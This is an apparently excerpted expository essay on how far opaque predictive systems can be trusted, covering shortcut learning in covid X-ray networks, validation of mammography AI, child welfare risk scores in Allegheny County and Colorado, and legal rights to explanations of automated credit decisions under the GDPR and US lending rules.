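In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect covid-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with how these groups had collected their images. Many had taken covid images from one source and images of other patients from another.

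To find out, DeGrave and colleagues built similar networks. Their covid images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. Their images without covid came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even in how the hospitals labelled their films, would perfectly separate the covid patients from the others.

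The networks did very well on images held back from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first set, performance dropped again. This surprised them, because the Spanish images all came from one region. But the X-rays of patients without covid came from a single hospital and those of patients with covid from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

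A drop in accuracy can have several causes, so the researchers tested other possible explanations. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler models did no better on outside images. Another was that "covid" meant something different in Spain, where the labels came from laboratory tests, than in journals, which tend to print X-rays that show obvious disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid.

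Next, to find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the shoulders and the letters that radiographers add to mark left and right. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to alter covid-negative X-rays so that they would pass as covid-positive, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs much as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed letters and changed the borders.

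At this point, the letters' influence on the network was only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers took one X-ray with covid and one without, swapped the letters and ran both images again. The network's odds of covid fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient who had it and rose by a factor of about a million for the patient who didn't. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the first patient's odds more than the letters did, and only four raised the second patient's odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the covid collection, also raised the odds sharply.

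This is called shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease.

The first test could not have revealed the shortcut. If all the covid images use one style of lettering and all the others use another, a program that looks only at the lettering will be right every time, both on the training images and on any images held back from the same collections. A million more images from those sources would give the same perfect score. In a hospital that uses one style for everybody, the program would do no better than guessing. The test of the pneumonia model similarly could not have revealed the problem with asthma.

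Images from other hospitals are a better test, but some shortcuts work on them too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray and still do so at a new hospital. If more men than women have covid in both places, a network that relies partly on sex will look accurate in both. They therefore concluded that even the accuracy that remained on the Spanish images was partly spurious, and that developers should have to examine what a model uses before doctors rely on it.

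### Later findings

The covid networks were early models that researchers built in a hurry from whatever images were public. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and it gives shortcuts as a major reason. It also says that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

Better collections seem to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can tell covid images from the others, the collection contains that shortcut. The networks for sharpness and contrast could both do this in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in any of three collections assembled by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, which is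 also the name of the Spanish source from which DeGrave and colleagues took their covid images. The two results are compatible because a collection can be free of these particular shortcuts and still cause problems when combined with images from elsewhere.

Breast screening software has much better evidence behind it, but its accuracy still varies from place to place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which pools studies from 2015 to 2025, gives an average AUC of about 0.89 for software working alone, but the expected range in a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. Neither a study's year nor its design explains the spread. The review advises every screening programme to test the software locally before using it. It also identifies only one randomised trial, MASAI, that had shown an increase in cancers found.

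*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes what such local testing can reveal. The researchers first ran Google's mammography program on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. With 39 months of follow-up, the program had higher sensitivity than the first radiologist (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). They found no systematic differences between demographic groups. They then ran the program live at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without using its output in anyone's care. The data had shifted, and they had to reset the threshold above which the program flags an image.

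Suppose a program flags any image that scores above 60, which picks out 5 women in 100. At a clinic with newer scanners, the images are slightly crisper and every score is a few points higher. The program flags 9 women in 100 there, although the clinic's patients are no more likely to have cancer. It may still rank the women correctly, so its AUC could be unchanged while unnecessary recalls almost double.

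### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the philosophical argument for relying on such systems. They call their position computational reliabilism. It holds that doctors are justified in believing a program's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow the steps. For example, a hospital may trust a program's chemotherapy doses because the program has been right most of the time. Reliability has to rest on evidence from outside the program, and they name four kinds:

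- verification and validation, which compare the program's output with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model;
- the history of successful and failed uses;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

They doubt that explanations can serve this purpose. The explanation of an opaque program usually comes from another program, and someone then has to show that the second one is right. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes an experiment that supports their doubts. Researchers made saliency maps for a trained network and for a copy with random weights. The maps were often much the same, which makes them poor evidence of what the trained network had learned.

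But the work on chest X-rays shows a way around this problem. DeGrave and colleagues used the saliency maps to decide where to look, then changed the letters and watched the output, so they didn't have to rely on the maps alone. Their knowledge was therefore at the second level of the earlier table, intervention.

Proper robustness analysis requires much the same experiment. The covid networks passed the test on held-back images, which is the most common form of validation. To catch the fault, a hospital would have needed to check whether the results were artefacts, or ask an expert who knew where the images came from. So Durán and Jongsma's conditions are sensible, but they require more causal knowledge than the phrase "black box" suggests. Durán and Jongsma also accept that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability.

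Durán and Jongsma also say that a reliable result doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Suppose a program correctly predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Out of caution, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of this persuasive but still see reasons for fear. They begin with the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

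### Objections and replies

Grote complains that the four conditions are too vague. Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system as one more likely to give a trustworthy result than an unreliable process that gets lucky, so a program could qualify by being slightly better than a very poor predecessor. *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) replies that the list is open and that trust comes in degrees, and proposes adding measures of the uncertainty of each result. This still doesn't specify how reliable a program must be. The Swedish researchers did so when they set their 20% limit on interval cancers, and other trials could do the same.

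Grote also points out that a program's good average performance may not show that it is right about a given patient. Drug trials have the same weakness, as he says, and so does a radiologist's record. The weakness matters less when something else checks the result. In the AI group, the clinics recalled 1,110 women and found cancer in 338, so about seven in ten recalls were false alarms, which further examination could correct. A woman with a low score and a clear reading gets no further examination, so the clinic has little to offer her beyond the average and one radiologist's opinion.

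Grote's objection about changing conditions is harder to answer. London, the ethicist who defended the pneumonia model as a predictor, wants regulators to judge medical AI by the same standards as drugs. Grote replies that researchers can often apply the results of a drug trial to ordinary practice if the participants were representative, but a program may fail at another hospital in the same city because the cameras are different. He cites an eye disease program that had outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The NHS study supports Grote's objection, although it also shows that researchers can notice such a shift and correct it before any patient is affected.

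Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a less accurate program could do patients more good if doctors understand it. An accurate program helps patients only if doctors act sensibly on its advice, and experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make a small mistake, especially if they can't see how it works. London had called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", and Hatherley and colleagues think a blanket preference for accuracy may be another. Grote has the opposite worry, that junior doctors may defer to a program when it is wrong.

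Both worries are reasonable, but the Swedish trial largely addresses them for its own setting because it measured how radiologists performed while using the program. If some ignored good advice and others followed bad advice, the results already include the harm. The trial can't show whether a readable program would have done better still, because no group used one. The claim that people work better with readable systems is itself causal, and the evidence for it is mixed. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in simple, readable models because they had too much information to take in.

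### Tests before and after a program goes into use

Before accepting a program without an explanation, a hospital should state what the program will do and which practice it will replace. MASAI supports using Transpara to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram, but not removing radiologists entirely, because at least one read every mammogram in the trial.

The developers should then test the program on images from clinics and scanners not used in its training, and the patients with and without the disease should come from the same places. Someone who knows how clinics produce these images should look for shortcuts in the training data. The developers can then alter details that ought to be irrelevant, such as lettering, and see whether the output changes. These checks don't require understanding the network's weights, but they do require a good idea of what causes cancer or pneumonia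 to show up on an X-ray and what else might affect the image.

If the program passes, a randomised trial should compare it with current practice on an outcome that matters to patients, with a limit set in advance on how much worse the program may do. The researchers should report results separately for the groups in which the program might fail. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved consistently across ages and breast densities, but a clinic whose patients differ in other ways from the Swedish women in that study would need its own figures.

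Each new clinic should first run the program without acting on its output, as the NHS sites did, and adjust the threshold if necessary. Staff also need preparation. Durán and Jongsma expect doctors to be able to judge whether a result is reasonable and whether the input was good, and to watch for a decline in their own skills. Such a decline also matters for the trial's result, because the radiologists who produced it had learned to read mammograms without the program.

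The clinic has to keep monitoring after that, and the most important figures take a long time to collect. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year will find about 64 cancers if the program works as well as it did in Sweden, and about 50 if the benefit disappears completely. Chance commonly moves a count of 64 by about eight in either direction, so one bad year would be weak evidence of a problem. Interval cancers are rarer, at about 16 a year, and can take two years to appear. The clinic should therefore also track the share of images that score 10, which it can check every week, and repeat the silent run whenever the supplier updates the program or the clinic buys a new scanner.

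## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: what staff learn from seeing many scores

People who work with a program for years form expectations about it, like the loan officer who thought the bank's model scored the self-employed too low. Researchers have studied this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child abuse hotline began working with computer-generated risk scores in 2016. The staff became fairly good at guessing the scores in advance. When the software miscalculated some scores, the staff's decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones they were shown. But staff often couldn't say why a particular family had scored high, and some of what they believed about the tool was wrong.

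### From a phone call to a score

When a teacher or relative calls the hotline about a child, a call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. The records can contain hundreds of entries, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses them into one number.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the version of the screening tool that the county launched in August 2016. It contained two models, both fitted to reports the county received between 2010 and 2014. One estimated how likely the agency was to place the child outside the home, and the other how likely someone was to call about the child again. Both used records of earlier child welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected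 with the report.

The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of the cases. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children. Suppose an older child scores 6 for placement and 9 for another call, and a younger one scores 12 and 17. The screener sees the 17, but not which child or model it came from. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory" flag. Staff could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

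In 2018 the county added the type of allegation to the tool because staff had asked for it, and stopped using public benefit records, according to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The county's human services department says the tool should help staff miss fewer children at risk, carry out fewer needless investigations and use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). It also says screeners are always free to weigh the score against everything else they know.

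### Learning by guessing

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline office twice within two weeks and spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They listened to 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. This is a small sample from one office, but it shows how staff reasoned while they worked.

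Most of the staff knew very little about the tool, even after years of using it. They had learned how to run it, but few could remember being told which facts it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about this. The county had withheld this information from staff because the tool's designers worried that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. However, anyone could read detailed documentation of the model on the web.

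The staff taught themselves about the tool. Screeners would research a family, bet on the score, and then run the tool. They discussed surprising scores with each other. Some also ran the tool twice on slightly different versions of a report, for example with and without a certain relative, to see how that changed the score.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the published description of the model:

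| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: substance abuse records and juvenile probation raised it, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and public benefits no longer counted |
| More people on the report raise it | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it |
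| Younger victims raise it | Largely correct |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong since 2018 |

The mistake about family size is easy to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that each adult adds two points and each child takes one away. A report with three adults and three children will score two points higher than a report with one of each. A screener who sees many such reports will expect big families to score high, and she will usually be right. But she will guess too high for a single mother of six. If the mother asks whether the number of children counted against her, the screener will wrongly say yes.

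Staff can discover this kind of mistake by running the tool again with different inputs. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference to the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy case and watched the score go up. Adding the allegations was an intervention in the sense used earlier, and the higher score refuted the screener's belief.

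Other reruns are harder to interpret. Removing a father from a report also removes his criminal record, his history with the agency and one parent from the count, so the change in score doesn't show which of these mattered. One supervisor also saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the report. If that can happen, a three-point drop after removing the father may have nothing to do with him.

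Staff had no good way to test some of their other beliefs. Several thought the tool gave higher scores to poor families and to families from disadvantaged racial groups, but they couldn't tell whether it used race and income directly or other facts correlated with them. To find out, they would have had to enter false information in a child's record, and even that would have tested only the direct effect.

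Secrecy didn't fully prevent the behaviour the designers feared. One worker described holding back when entering allegations to avoid raising the score unfairly. Secrecy also made some staff distrust the tool, and one compared using it to "religious faith".

### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county found that the software had been miscalculating some of the model's inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero when the records contained other values, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff saw for 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports that staff had no choice about, such as allegations of sexual abuse. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close.

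Among reports that displayed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been similar. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were also as likely to investigate reports that should have displayed the mandatory flag as reports that did, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

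The staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that displayed the mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they overrode mistaken flags not much more often than flags overall. Some of the mistaken flags may have been near misses, with a correct score of 17.

These figures are evidence that staff made good decisions, but they don't show that anyone spotted an error. A screener who ignored the score and read the file would have produced a similar pattern, because the correct history was still in the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access to the records a key reason for the results, and they note that staff had previously been trained to decide without a score. Staff therefore seem to have made up for the fault in many individual cases without finding it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have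 found it if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but that staff might also have trusted this summary and stopped reading the files.

Staff paid some attention to the score. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that met the rule for a mandatory flag, up from 58%, while the investigation rate for all reports stayed at about 45%.

Another difficulty is that the fault didn't affect families at random. A count can only drop to zero by mistake if it was above zero, so the fault mostly affected families with a history. If calls about those families also tend to be more alarming, screeners could have reached the right decisions from the calls alone. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same title, reanalysed the data and adjusted for the type of allegation, the time of year and the individual screener.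 They again found that staff mostly compensated for scores that were too low, but also that the flag had some influence of its own. In otherwise similar reports, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower when a flag that should have appeared was missing. They call the non-random errors a crucial limitation, and no adjustment of this kind can remove it completely.

### Two studies in Colorado

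The Allegheny records can't show whether children are better off when staff see a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question in a large Colorado county with a similar tool. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the trial included 4,681 children. The workers knew what kinds of facts the tool used and what it predicted, but received no explanation of individual scores.

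The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records. They combined six outcomes, including injuries and emergency visits that better care might have prevented, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were visible (p = 0.046, so a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty if the tool had no effect). Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, but the evidence for this difference is somewhat weaker (p = 0.068). These results are encouraging but inconclusive, partly because the researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them.

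The scores seem to have helped in a surprising way, by changing which children workers chose to investigate. Workers who saw the scores did not carry out more investigations overall, or even investigate more of the high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, and on 6% when it had not. Teams that saw the score also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which let them concentrate on how the new allegation compared with it. They admit that any number on the screen might have had some of this effect by reminding people to look at the history.

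Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of similar meetings about 207 reports in Douglas, another Colorado county. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for instance by saying the tool put too much weight on the past. The study found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The workers' explanations may have been right, but they were causal hypotheses, and they let the team keep the decision it had already reached.

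### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgments were often excellent, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were poor. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

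The guessing game comes close to meeting both conditions, because the tool applies the same formula to every report and the screener finds out within moments whether her guess was right. Unsurprisingly, the staff got better at guessing. But their skill would have become outdated whenever the county changed the model, as it did in 2018.

Judging whether a child is in danger is very different because the regularities are weak. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.72 for the Allegheny tool and 0.76 for the Colorado one. Even among Colorado children with the top score, the predicted chance of removal within two years was only 48%. A screener may have better cues than the tool because she has spoken to the caller, but no one can be sure how good those cues are.

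Prompt feedback is the condition child welfare most clearly lacks. The tool predicts events up to two years away. If a screener recommends an investigation, the case passes to someone else. If she doesn't, she may never hear of the family again unless another person calls. Even a removal is ambiguous feedback because, as one Allegheny screener pointed out, only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement raises the risk of removal. Staff could also question a score in a comment box, but they rarely got a reply they found useful, and some recalled replies that only explained why the score was right.

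Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing where their skill ends, and that confidence is a poor guide to that boundary. A screener who wins most of her bets might reasonably feel that she understands the tool, but her wins show only that she can predict it.

### Predicting, correcting and explaining

Predicting a score requires only association, the first level of the earlier table. Such predictions are useful because a screener who expects a 17 and gets a 4 has reason to check the file. But scores that were presumably correct often surprised the Allegheny staff, so surprise alone is weak evidence of an error. Staff who learned the tool in its first year may also have come to see some of the miscalculated scores as normal.

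Staff need evidence beyond the score itself to tell that it is wrong. If the software misread the records, a screener can find the error by comparing the records with the values the software used, provided she can see both. A score can also be calculated correctly from the records and still be misleading about the child. In one Allegheny case, staff thought a score was high mainly because the report included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but a relative whom the caller described as worrying was staying with the family. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score. Staff could recognise these situations without knowing the model's weights because they knew things that were not in the data.

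Explaining why a family received its score requires knowing what in the system caused it. Someone can test a single factor by changing that entry and rerunning the tool. Explaining the whole score requires looking up the weights or using software that reports each factor's contribution. Years of guessing are a poor substitute, as the mistake about family size shows. Kawakami and colleagues quote a screener who admitted that staff constantly assume one particular factor must be driving the score.

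### Does a reviewer need the tool's reasons?

When a law or an agency requires human review, the reviewer is expected to answer for the result. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that she can't properly do this without an explanation of the system's recommendation. A program can't bear moral responsibility, and its developers often can't foresee what it will recommend in a particular case, so a human must take responsibility for the decision or nobody will be responsible for it. But people are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.

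Baum and colleagues focus on cases where the reviewer and the system disagree. The system may have detected something she missed, or it may have made a mistake. Without its reasons, she can't tell which, so either following or overruling it is partly a guess. They therefore want systems to give the kind of reasons a colleague would give, meaning considerations that count in favour of the recommendation.

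The Allegheny findings count against the strongest version of this argument. Staff saw no reasons for the scores, yet they investigated most of the families whose scores were too low, and investigators usually agreed that those families needed help. The Colorado teams also seem to have made better decisions with unexplained scores. A reviewer with good evidence of her own can make a sound decision and defend it. For example, if she closes a report because the father is in jail and the caller described no danger, her justification doesn't depend on the score.

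But the argument is much stronger when the score changes the decision. Some Allegheny staff believed that managers were watching how often they overrode the mandatory flags, and said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched the same person switch to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low for a mandatory flag. This screener could have given no reason for the change except the score. The 57% of mistaken flags that led to investigations raise the same worry, although staff may have had their own good reasons in many of those cases.

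A reviewer needs the tool's reasons to the extent that she relies on the tool, but people don't always know how much they rely on it. An agency could find out by having screeners record a recommendation before they see the score. Fogliato and colleagues cite mixed results on whether this technique stops people from relying too much or too little on a program, but it would at least record which decisions changed after screeners saw the score.

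For those decisions, the reviewer should be able to see which child and which facts contributed most to the score, and what values the software read from the records. She should also be able to change an entry in a copy of the report and run it again, which is nearly what one Allegheny screener asked for. Providing this feature would require intervention-level knowledge of the system, but not a full understanding of the model. For every decision, she needs to know what the score predicts, because a two-year risk of removal isn't the same as immediate danger, and several staff were unsure how to combine the two. She also needs the original records, enough time to read them, and permission to disagree with the score. Regular reports on what later happened to the families would give her some of the feedback the job lacks, although they would arrive late and contain little about families that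 nobody visited.

The family may also need an explanation, but the caseworker who visits them can't see the score. One supervisor described how hard it was to explain to caseworkers why they had to visit a family when the supervisor had thought the report should be closed. If the parents ask why the caseworker has come, she can tell them what the caller alleged. But if the supervisor sent her because of the score, the allegation alone doesn't faithfully explain the visit.

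## Credit scoring: what the law accepts as an explanation

Laws in Europe and the United States entitle many people who are refused credit to some explanation, whereas a parent in Allegheny County may never learn that a score led to a caseworker's visit. To comply with these laws, a company needs to know a good deal about what its program does with a person's data, but almost nothing about why people fail to pay.

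### A ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran the check. CK's attempts to find out why she was rated this way led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading European ruling on explaining automated decisions.

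CK first complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company had already told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that a trade secret protected everything else. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company because CK couldn't work out from what it had told her how it had arrived at her score.

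Even if the statement was true, it explained very little. Suppose a score gives up to 30 points each for age, sex and address, and a woman gets 25, 25 and 2. The three factors have equal weight, but her address accounts for 28 of the 38 points she is missing. She can't know this unless someone tells her how many points she got for each factor.

The 2019 ruling became final, but the company told CK nothing new. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, still decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value.

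By this time, the Vienna court had reason to doubt that the company had told CK the truth. The information the company had sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, but the phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because it considered her a poor credit risk. In 2022 the court asked the EU judges what counts as meaningful information, and whether CK had to be able to check it.

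### What the company has to explain

The judges started with the wording of Article 15 in several languages. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch version and "relevant" in the Romanian, while the words used in the English and German versions can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

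In February 2025 the court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and make clear to her which of her data the company had used.

The judges held that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step gives most people an intelligible explanation. The expert's second item is therefore not a sufficient answer on its own. The judges also held that a complicated calculation doesn't relieve a company of its duty to explain. Someone at the company therefore has to understand the program well enough to summarise it correctly.

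The words "actually applied" require the explanation to describe accurately how the applicant's score was produced. A company that only describes how credit scores generally work has not complied, even if the applicant finds its explanation clear and convincing.

The judges based the duty to explain on what CK might do with the explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, she can ask for human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. To do this properly, she has to understand the reasons for the decision. For example, if the company tells her that her address lowered her score, she can object that she left that address two years ago.

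For credit profiles, the judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it a sufficient explanation for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Vienna court remained free to decide otherwise. A company needs only the second level of the earlier table, intervention, to produce such a statement.

### Trade secrets and false explanations

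Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a company's trade secrets. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state can't decide the outcome of every conflict between secrecy and access in advance. A company that claims the material contains trade secrets or information about other people must now give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

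The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if companies could make one up. Its expert had proposed that CK should also receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With such a list, someone could test the company's explanation. Suppose a company claims that age, sex and address each contribute up to 30 points and nothing else counts. Two people of the same age and sex at different addresses score 80 and 35. Address could explain a difference of at most 30 points, not 45, so the explanation is false. The comparison doesn't show the true rule, since the program might give address more weight or use some undisclosed fact.

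The EU judges didn't give CK a general right to carry out this kind of check herself. They said she could obtain the profile prepared for the phone operator if the company had withheld it, and the company would have to explain any difference between that profile and the result sent to her. Any protected information would go to the data protection authority or the court, and the GDPR allows these authorities to demand all the information they need for their work.

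This is a sensible division of labour if the authority does more than read the documents. It could take CK's file, change the entries the company claims were important, and rerun the program that produced the score. A statement about how changed data would affect the score is especially easy to check this way because it predicts a definite result.

### Counterfactual explanations

The judges' suggestion resembles a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the program returned a certain result because particular inputs had certain values, and that it would have returned a different result if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because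 she earns £30,000 and would have lent to her if she earned £45,000.

The method was meant to let people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change. It doesn't require a company to publish its program or an applicant to understand that program, which helps with both difficulties in CK's case.

Many different changes would usually reverse a refusal, so the method looks for a small one. If *x* is the applicant's file, *x′* an altered file, *f* the model and *y′* the score she needs, the computer searches for the *x′* that minimises

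λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part penalises missing the required score, and the number λ sets how heavily. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered file is from the real one.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to three times their years in their present job, and requires a score of at least 50. One applicant earns 38,000 and has been in her job for three years, so she scores 38 + 9 = 47. She would have reached 50 with an income of 41,000, or with four years in the job.

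Which change is smaller depends on how the lender compares income with years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that entry typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and time in a job by four years, raising her income by 3,000 counts as 0.3 and adding a year counts as 0.25, so the computer reports the year. If time in a job typically varies by only two years, the extra year counts as 0.5 and the computer reports the income instead, even though the lending formula is the same.

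A company can therefore choose between several true explanations, and may have reasons to prefer one. Suppose the lender's formula also gave men three extra points. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that an income of 41,000 would have been enough, without mentioning that a man with her file would have passed, which a judge hearing a discrimination complaint would need to know. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which makes such an omission less likely but doesn't prevent it. The duty to let people understand which of their data the company used protects them better, because a list of those data would have to include the applicant's sex.

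### When the applicant follows the explanation

Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that an income of 41,000 would have been enough. She finds a new employer who pays exactly that and applies for credit again. Her years in the job have gone back to zero, so she now scores 41, which is worse than before.

The lender was right that the model would have accepted her file with an income of 41 instead of 38. But the statement was wrong as advice, because the way she raised her income also changed her years in the job.

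| What she does | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise from her present employer | 41 | 3 | 50 |
| Stays another year on the same pay | 38 | 4 | 50 |
| Moves to a new employer for 41,000 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Moves to a new employer for 50,000 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Each row of the table starts with an action and then gives its effects on the file. Research on recourse, meaning what a person can do to reverse a decision, is based on the same idea. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, presented in 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argue that people need to know which actions would help them, and that finding those actions requires a causal model of how the facts in the file affect each other.

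Ignoring such effects can also make recourse look harder than it is. In one of their examples, a bank adds a person's salary to five times her bank balance and requires a score of 225,000. She earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, so her score is 200,000. If her balance stayed fixed, she would need a raise of 25,000. But suppose each person's balance depends on their salary, and equals 30% of it plus an amount particular to that person. For her, that amount is 25,000 - 22,500 = 2,500. A raise of 10,000 would then be enough, because on a salary of 85,000 her balance would be 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 and her score would be 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000.

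The calculation follows Pearl's method for counterfactuals. It estimates what is particular to this person from the known facts, changes one factor, and works out the consequences with that estimate held fixed.

The method works only if its equations are right. A lender rarely knows how much of a raise an applicant would save, and a rule fitted to other people's records may not hold for that applicant. A related paper by Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues shows that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, so they look for actions that are likely to succeed given what is known. Even good advice can go out of date if the lender changes its model before the applicant returns.

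The simple counterfactual is still useful if the applicant wants to contest the refusal because she was already earning 41,000 and the lender had an old payslip. It becomes a problem when a lender offers it as guidance. A lender who knows the formula could avoid the worst mistakes without an elaborate causal model, by warning her that changing employers would reset her years in the job.

### Principal reasons in the United States

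American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle rejected applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. It may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, but it needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant hadn't lived at her address for long enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

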